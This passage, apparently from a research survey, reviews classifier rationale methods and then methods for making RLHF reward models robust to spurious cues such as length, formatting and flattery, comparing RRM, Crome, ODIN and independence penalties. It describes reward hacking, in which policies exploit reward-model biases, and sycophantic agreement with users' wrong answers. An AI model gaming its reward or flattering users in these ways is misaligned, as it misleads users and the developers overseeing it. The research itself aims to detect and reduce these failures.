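| Beer: smell | 50.8 ± 4.0 | 56.0 ± 10.8 | 77.8 ± 11.9 | 93.6 ± 2.8 |
| Beer: palate | 30.9 ± 5.9 | 23.1 ± 3.9 | 24.7 ± 5.4 | 37.6 ± 21.0 |
| Hotel: location | 60.3 ± 6.9 | 71.0 ± 4.1 | 84.7 ± 2.2 | 88.0 ± 0.8 |
| Hotel: service | 64.7 ± 4.0 | 66.8 ± 4.3 | 70.0 ± 5.4 | 74.0 ± 4.5 |
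| Hotel: cleanliness | 50.5 ± 7.2 | 55.8 ± 2.7 | 53.9 ± 15.7 | 56.0 ± 17.1 |
| Generated: headphones | 56.9 ± 4.9 | 50.3 ± 8.9 | 57.9 ± 7.6 | 63.2 ± 5.2 |
| Generated: restaurants | 41.3 ± 7.5 | 54.6 ± 5.0 | 51.5 ± 11.7 | 57.4 ± 17.2 |

The final round has the highest average in every row. The improvement is strongest for Smell, where precision rose from 56.0 to 77.8 to 93.6 and the runs ended close together. Location also improved clearly, mostly in the first round.

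The weak cases look roughly consistent with a threshold. On palate, the first selectors were wrong more than three times out of four. The final average of 37.6 has a standard deviation of 21.0, which is roughly what one run in the sixties and two in the twenties would produce. On cleanliness, the average did not change, but the standard deviation grew from 2.7 to 17.1, so some runs must have improved while others got worse. On the restaurant reviews, two of the three runs settled on food and the third on another aspect. This is not really an error, since the prompt was only for an overall rating and did not specify which aspect should explain it.

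Some of the gain may come from training more selectors. The MMI selector in each run is the best of three by held-out loss, whereas a five-round run trains well over a dozen selectors and chooses among them repeatedly. A fairer baseline would use the same amount of computation on more random starts. This might help most on appearance, where the MMI runs varied by more than 20 points.

The baselines also omit the causal rationale methods of 2023, token flipping and minimum conditional dependence. Plyler and Chi explain that many methods are tied to selecting words, while the complement method carries over directly to sentences. That is not a strong reason to omit these two, because the theorem behind token flipping allows whole sentences, and minimum conditional dependence only compares predictions from the full text and from the rationale. The scores also can't be compared with the F1 tables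 given earlier, since they measure precision for a single sentence and the tables report F1 for 10% of the words.

The approaches can be combined, though. Plyler and Chi point out that any rationale method can replace MMI in each round, because the swapping happens outside training. In the example above, a causal criterion that lowered the first selector's error rate from 0.65 to 0.45 would change the final outcome from taste to smell. No experiment has yet shown this on real reviews. Both papers measure success mainly by agreement with human marks, and neither tests accuracy on data in which the correlation between aspects has changed.

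### Related methods up to 2026

*CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) also lets a selector, SPECTRA, choose the words to replace. A language model then fills the gaps with text for the opposite label. When SPECTRA masked up to half of each film review, a separate classifier agreed with the intended label for 93% of the edits, about the same as for edits by people. When it masked up to 30%, the classifier agreed for 76% of the edits.

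They compared adding the copies alone with also applying a penalty that links each original to its copy. The penalty trains a new selector to pick the words the first selector masked in the original and the words the language model inserted in the copy. Accuracy on Amazon reviews was 86.0% with neither, 86.4% with the copies and 86.8% with the penalty. On Yelp it was 88.5%, 89.1% and 89.3%. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. Agreement with human marks on film reviews rose from 0.673 to 0.676 with the copies and 0.690 with the penalty. On human-edited SNLI pairs, however, the penalty lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 67.0%. Because the penalty trains the new selector to copy the first one's choices, it would also pass on the first selector's mistakes.

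Other work replaces the selector with the classifier's own attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each word. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dually Self-Improved Counterfactual Data Augmentation Using Large Language Model*, mask the three phrases with the most attention, one at a time, and have a language model rewrite them. They then train the language model to prefer rewrites that move the classifier's prediction furthest towards the new label. On a difficult subset of SNLI, this raised F1 from 58.3 to 64.9, compared with 62.8 when a language model also chose the phrases. The gains on MNLI were about 2 points. The method uses the same classifier to select phrases and score edits, so a spurious cue that the classifier relies on could pass both steps. The paper did not test for this.

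The iFlip method from the last section repeatedly revises a single edit rather than repeating the whole round, and Wang, Wang and Feldhus retrain the classifier only at the end. Training on the resulting copies raised accuracy on film reviews from 77.9% to between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the feedback the language model received. For SNLI pairs with an edited first sentence, accuracy fell from 40.9% to between 37.4% and 40.4% with every kind of feedback. Unlike a new round of selector training, repeated revision does not correct the choice of what counts as evidence.

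*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from the spurious text instead of the target text. A language model proposes surface cues, such as negation, and writes a short program to detect each one in any input. The method keeps the cues that correlate with a label in statistical tests. Another language model then edits each remaining cue out of sample texts without changing their meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction depends on it. For the cues that affect predictions, the method uses the programs to sort the training data into groups, then retrains the classifier's last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group.

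On MNLI, the tests confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. Rebalancing the data improved accuracy by up to 12.6 points on HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on shared words. This approach suits cues that a short program can recognise. It is harder to apply to praise for a beer's taste, which reviewers can word in many ways. The tests can also show that no fix is needed. On film sentiment, they found no cue that the classifier depended on, and rebalancing the data on the rejected cues did not help.

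## Reward models for language models

Developers usually train a chat model on human preferences in two stages. First, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A *reward model* learns to give each answer a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the choice. For a prompt q and answers a₁ and a₂,

P(a₁ preferred to a₂) = σ(r(q, a₁) − r(q, a₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ),

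and training minimises −log σ(r(q, chosen) − r(q, rejected)). In the second stage, the developer trains the chat model, now called the *policy*, to produce answers with high scores while staying close to its starting point. A simpler option is *best-of-N* sampling, which draws N answers from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score.

A reward model can pick up spurious correlations like any other classifier. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 80% of chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, counting words gives 80% accuracy. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who work on rationales.) In the paper's own training data, about 60% of chosen answers were longer. Annotators also tend to favour answers that agree with them, and bold type or bullet points may be more common in chosen answers. The second stage makes these errors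 worse because the policy, unlike the people whose texts an ordinary classifier receives, is pushed by training towards whatever the reward model overrates. The resulting long, flattering or heavily formatted answers are examples of *reward hacking*.

### An independence penalty on rewards

*Beyond Reward Hacking* adapts the causal graph of Veitch and colleagues. X is now a prompt and an answer, Z is a nuisance attribute such as length, and Y is the preference label. X has the same three parts as a product review. The true reward influences the label, but Z also influences the label directly because human judgements are biased. Annotators read the answers before choosing, so the problem is in the causal direction, where X causes Y, and an invariant reward must be independent of Z.

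The method adds an MMD penalty to the preference loss. Because length has many values, the method sorts answers into M bins by length and adds up the MMD between the rewards in every pair of bins. A second variant applies the penalty to chosen and rejected answers separately, which corresponds to the conditional pattern.

The length experiments used 10, 20 or 30 bins and batches of 128 preference pairs, or 256 answers. With 30 equally full bins, each bin holds fewer than nine answers, or about four in the conditional variant, which is too few for a stable estimate.

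The bins also mix answers to different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 150 words, another has answers of 300 and 400 words, and the bins separate answers above and below 200 words. A reward model that gives the longer answer to each prompt +1 and the shorter one −1 produces the same rewards in both bins, so the penalty is zero even though the longer answer always scores higher. Narrower bins would reveal this length bias, but each would hold even fewer answers.

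A method that estimates the usual reward at each length and subtracts it had a similar result. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this correction on five reward models. The average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, but rose from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the correlation within a prompt, because it chooses among answers to the same prompt. The MMD penalty may do better at reducing this correlation. When *Beyond Reward Hacking* ranked 50 answers to each prompt by reward, a larger penalty weight moved shorter answers up the ranking.

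### Results for four biases

In the flattery experiment, the training prompts contained a question and the user's tentative answer. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer in 80% of pairs and before the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained policies and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

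The causal graph for this dataset explains the difference. The label determined which answer got the phrase, so these data are anti-causal, even if real preference data are not, and the conditional penalty is the appropriate one. The test is also narrower than its name suggests, because the user's tentative answer was always correct. It therefore measures the use of a stock phrase, not agreement with false claims.

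A second test turned sentiment classification into preference data, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. The researchers filtered the reviews so that every positive one mentioned a concept, such as food. The table shows results averaged over three concepts per dataset. Bias is how far mentioning the concept shifts predictions towards either label, and accuracy is measured on reviews that mention it.

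| Reward model | Yelp: bias | Yelp: accuracy | IMDB: bias | IMDB: accuracy | Amazon: bias | Amazon: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.9 | 70.1% | 18.2 | 73.9% | 9.9 | 67.0% |
| Marginal penalty | 3.8 | 97.7% | 11.7 | 88.0% | 2.3 | 65.3% |
| Conditional penalty | 0.6 | 98.6% | 6.2 | 57.6% | 1.8 | 82.4% |

The conditional penalty reduced bias most on all three datasets. If the bins record only whether a review mentions food, the marginal penalty cannot detect the shortcut from "food" to "positive". A reward model that uses the shortcut gives one high and one low score to each review's two answers, whether or not the review mentions food. The shortcut is visible in the scores of only the chosen answers, because the correct answer gets a low score when a negative review mentions food.

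The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The conditional penalty brought accuracy on IMDB close to chance, and for one Amazon concept, the ordinary model scored only 38.3% on reviews that did not mention the concept. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that some training runs may have failed.

In the length experiments, policies trained with either the conditional or the marginal penalty had higher win rates against their starting model than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty. Each method had a similar number of runs. In the discrimination experiments, the researchers sorted prompts into 60 bins by age group, gender and race. The average discrimination score of the policy's decisions fell from 0.121 to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and to 0.058 with the marginal penalty. Most of the reduction came from prompts that indicated race and gender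 only through a person's name.

### Adding pairs of answers

Liu and colleagues divide the causes of a preference into a contextual signal, which depends on the prompt and both answers, and artifacts such as length or formatting, which depend on the answers alone. Their method, RRM, reuses answers from other prompts to remove the influence of artifacts. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead has a language model write new answers.

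| Method | Added pair | Label |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | an answer to this prompt and an answer to another prompt | the answer to this prompt wins |
| RRM | two answers to other prompts | tie |
| Crome | an answer and a version improved in one respect | the improved version wins |
| Crome | an answer and a version made worse in one respect | the original wins |
| Crome | two answers placed under an unrelated prompt | tie |

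RRM draws two other examples for each prompt, which gives eight new pairs with a winner and six ties. Every answer is paired with a prompt it wasn't written for equally often, so the winner of a new pair is longer only about half the time. The same holds for formatting and for unidentified artifacts. To save computation, Liu and colleagues scored a random half of the new pairs with an ordinary reward model and kept those it predicted wrongly or with low confidence. This increased the training set from 700,000 to 2.4 million pairs.

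The RRM paper argues that training on the added pairs removes the influence of artifacts on the label. But a model could first check whether both answers are on topic, and use length only if they are. Such a model would get every added pair right and still use length on the original pairs. RRM therefore makes the shortcut less useful on average but doesn't rule it out.

In practice, RRM reduced reliance on artifacts. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of chosen answers, trained an ordinary reward model and an RRM, and then inserted the phrase into candidate answers at random. Best-of-N sampling picked answers with the phrase less often when it used the RRM than when it used the ordinary model.

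On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, RRM raised average accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult chat prompts but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and programming.

### Editing what makes an answer good

Crome first asks a language model which qualities matter for a given question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then has the model change one of them in an existing answer. As with other edits that change the label, nobody has to list the spurious features in advance. To counter any spurious features that change along with the intended quality, Crome also places the same two answers under an unrelated prompt and labels them a tie. For a difference d between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

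−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is smallest when d = 0. (The paper subtracts this term from the total loss, but that would push tied answers apart, so the sign must be a misprint.)

Ties under an unrelated prompt leave the same loophole as in RRM, because neither answer is on topic. Crome's researchers also tried an on-topic version, which rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen one in content but not in style, and labels the two a tie. This version did best on reWordBench, which rewords prompts and answers without changing their meaning, while ties under unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench. These results are what one would expect if reward models exploit the loophole.

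The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for models that compare two answers directly.

| Base model | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.8% | 66.2% | 70.7% |

Crome's largest gains over RRM were usually in safety and reasoning, and it did slightly worse than RRM on ordinary chat with two of the three base models. Some of its advantage depends on the model that writes the edits. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, Crome led RRM by 5.3 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the edits, but by 2.6 points when the weaker Gemma 3 27B wrote them.

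In best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice of answer in 44.8% of cases and the ordinary model's in 21.9%. Crome did about as well against RRM, at 45.5% to 22.0%. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a later version of the paper also covers policy training. Crome raised the policies' length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended prompts, from 52.4% to 59.9%.

### Penalties against augmentation

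Nobody seems to have compared the MMD penalty directly with RRM or Crome on the same data. The Crome paper discusses the penalty but tests Crome only against RRM and an ordinary model, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* does not test augmentation.

The closest comparison is with ODIN, which penalises only length. ODIN trains two scores, one that correlates with length and one that does not, and discards the first. Liu and colleagues trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to pairs of its own answers labelled by a reward model. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

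| Reward model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM beat the penalty on AlpacaEval and scored about the same on MT-Bench. The ties made little difference, so nearly all of the gain came from pairs with one off-topic answer.

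Lamparth and colleagues describe another comparison with ODIN, in which Kim and colleagues (2026) added counterfactual preference pairs. The adjusted win rate was 37.2% with the added pairs, 19.0% with an ordinary reward model and 12.2% with ODIN. But the ODIN policy scored below its starting point of 17.0%, so the reimplementation may have been faulty. Both comparisons favour augmentation, but neither tests it against a penalty on whole distributions or on attributes other than length.

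*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) cites the invariance condition of Veitch and colleagues and splits a reward model's representation into causal and non-causal factors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) adds a known bias, such as jargon or vagueness, to rejected answers and trains the reward model to keep preferring the original chosen ones, which reduced all five biases it tested. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the wanted signal by measuring how well an answer reveals its prompt and using this measure as an extra training signal. This raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.6%.

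*DynaCF* (2026) comes closer to testing invariance itself. It edits the tone, formatting or verbosity of a chosen answer without changing the content, then measures how much the answer's lead over the rejected one changes and whether the preference flips.

### When a longer answer is better

A longer answer may deserve a higher score because it contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) asked for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same questions. Detailed answers won most often and concise ones least often. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length, acknowledges that human preferences may depend on length and that users sometimes ask for long answers.

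Independence can then be the wrong goal. Suppose half of all answers are complete, and 80% of complete answers are long, compared with 20% of incomplete ones. A reward model that gives complete answers 1 and incomplete ones 0 does not use length, yet its rewards average 0.8 for long answers and 0.2 for short ones. The marginal penalty would count against this model, but the conditional penalty would not, provided annotators always chose a complete answer over an incomplete one.

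The nuisance attribute here is padding, meaning words that add nothing, and word count is a poor proxy for it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore require only that wordiness not change whether a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one, rather than that the model ignore length altogether. They had a language model expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was wordy and sometimes scored a wrong answer above it.

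A study by Bu and colleagues (2025), summarised by Lamparth and colleagues, also provides evidence of overcorrection. Balancing the lengths of chosen and rejected answers lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer. Bu and colleagues' method lets the weight on length depend on the prompt. GPT-4o chose the resulting policy over the ordinary one by 37% to 28%, although its answers were shorter (228 tokens against 261).

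### Biases that remain

Removing one bias can also increase reliance on another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting a length penalty from each reward. They tested its factual recall with open questions (TriviaQA) and multiple-choice questions (MMLU), and asked it how confident it was in its answers to the open questions.

| Charge per 100 tokens | Average length (tokens) | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open-question accuracy | Stated confidence |
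|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 61% | 56% | 80% |
| 4 | 188 | 61% | 52% | 82% |
| 8 | 170 | 62% | 41% | 84% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models already tend to score low, but they did not test this explanation directly. The experiment covers one policy and one reward model, and the 41% figure is uncertain because it comes from four runs (the 95% interval is 29% to 52%). The experiment also used a simple length penalty rather than a causal one.

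However, a causal penalty offers no general protection against this. A policy that searches for high-scoring answers changes the process that generates the text, and the robustness theorem of Veitch and colleagues does not cover that kind of shift.

Benchmarks with fixed answers may not reveal the problem. Lamparth and colleagues construct four cases that differ only in the policy that training starts from and look identical on any such benchmark, even one that contains the true rewards. After training, the correction works cleanly in one case and with side effects in another. In the other two it does harm, by shifting the policy to another spurious feature or by removing too much. To distinguish the cases, a developer has to examine the trained policy's own answers and measure features other than the one corrected. None of the papers on the 30 published methods they survey, including RRM,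 Crome and the MMD penalty, reports enough to do this.

Many biases also survive in highly ranked reward models. Fein and colleagues tested five, most of them near the top of public leaderboards. Adding an expression of uncertainty to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. On questions that the models otherwise got right, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues also found two biases that had not been documented in reward models, towards answers in certain positions and towards the writing styles of particular language models. Removing a single direction from the model's internal representation reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases, but did not fix the bias towards agreeing with users.

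*HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 13 kinds of reward hacking and found severe failures on some kinds. Its analysis suggests that several directions in the representation capture reward hacking better than isolated surface cues do. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that existing methods for editing a trained reward model correct only biases specified in advance.

Automatic searches can help find other shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava applied their search for surface cues to RewardBench 2, a later version of the benchmark, without specifying the cues in advance. It found length and formatting cues in one part and apologetic refusals in the safety part. In the part about following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate cues was significant. That part may contain no shortcuts, or only ones that the search could not express.
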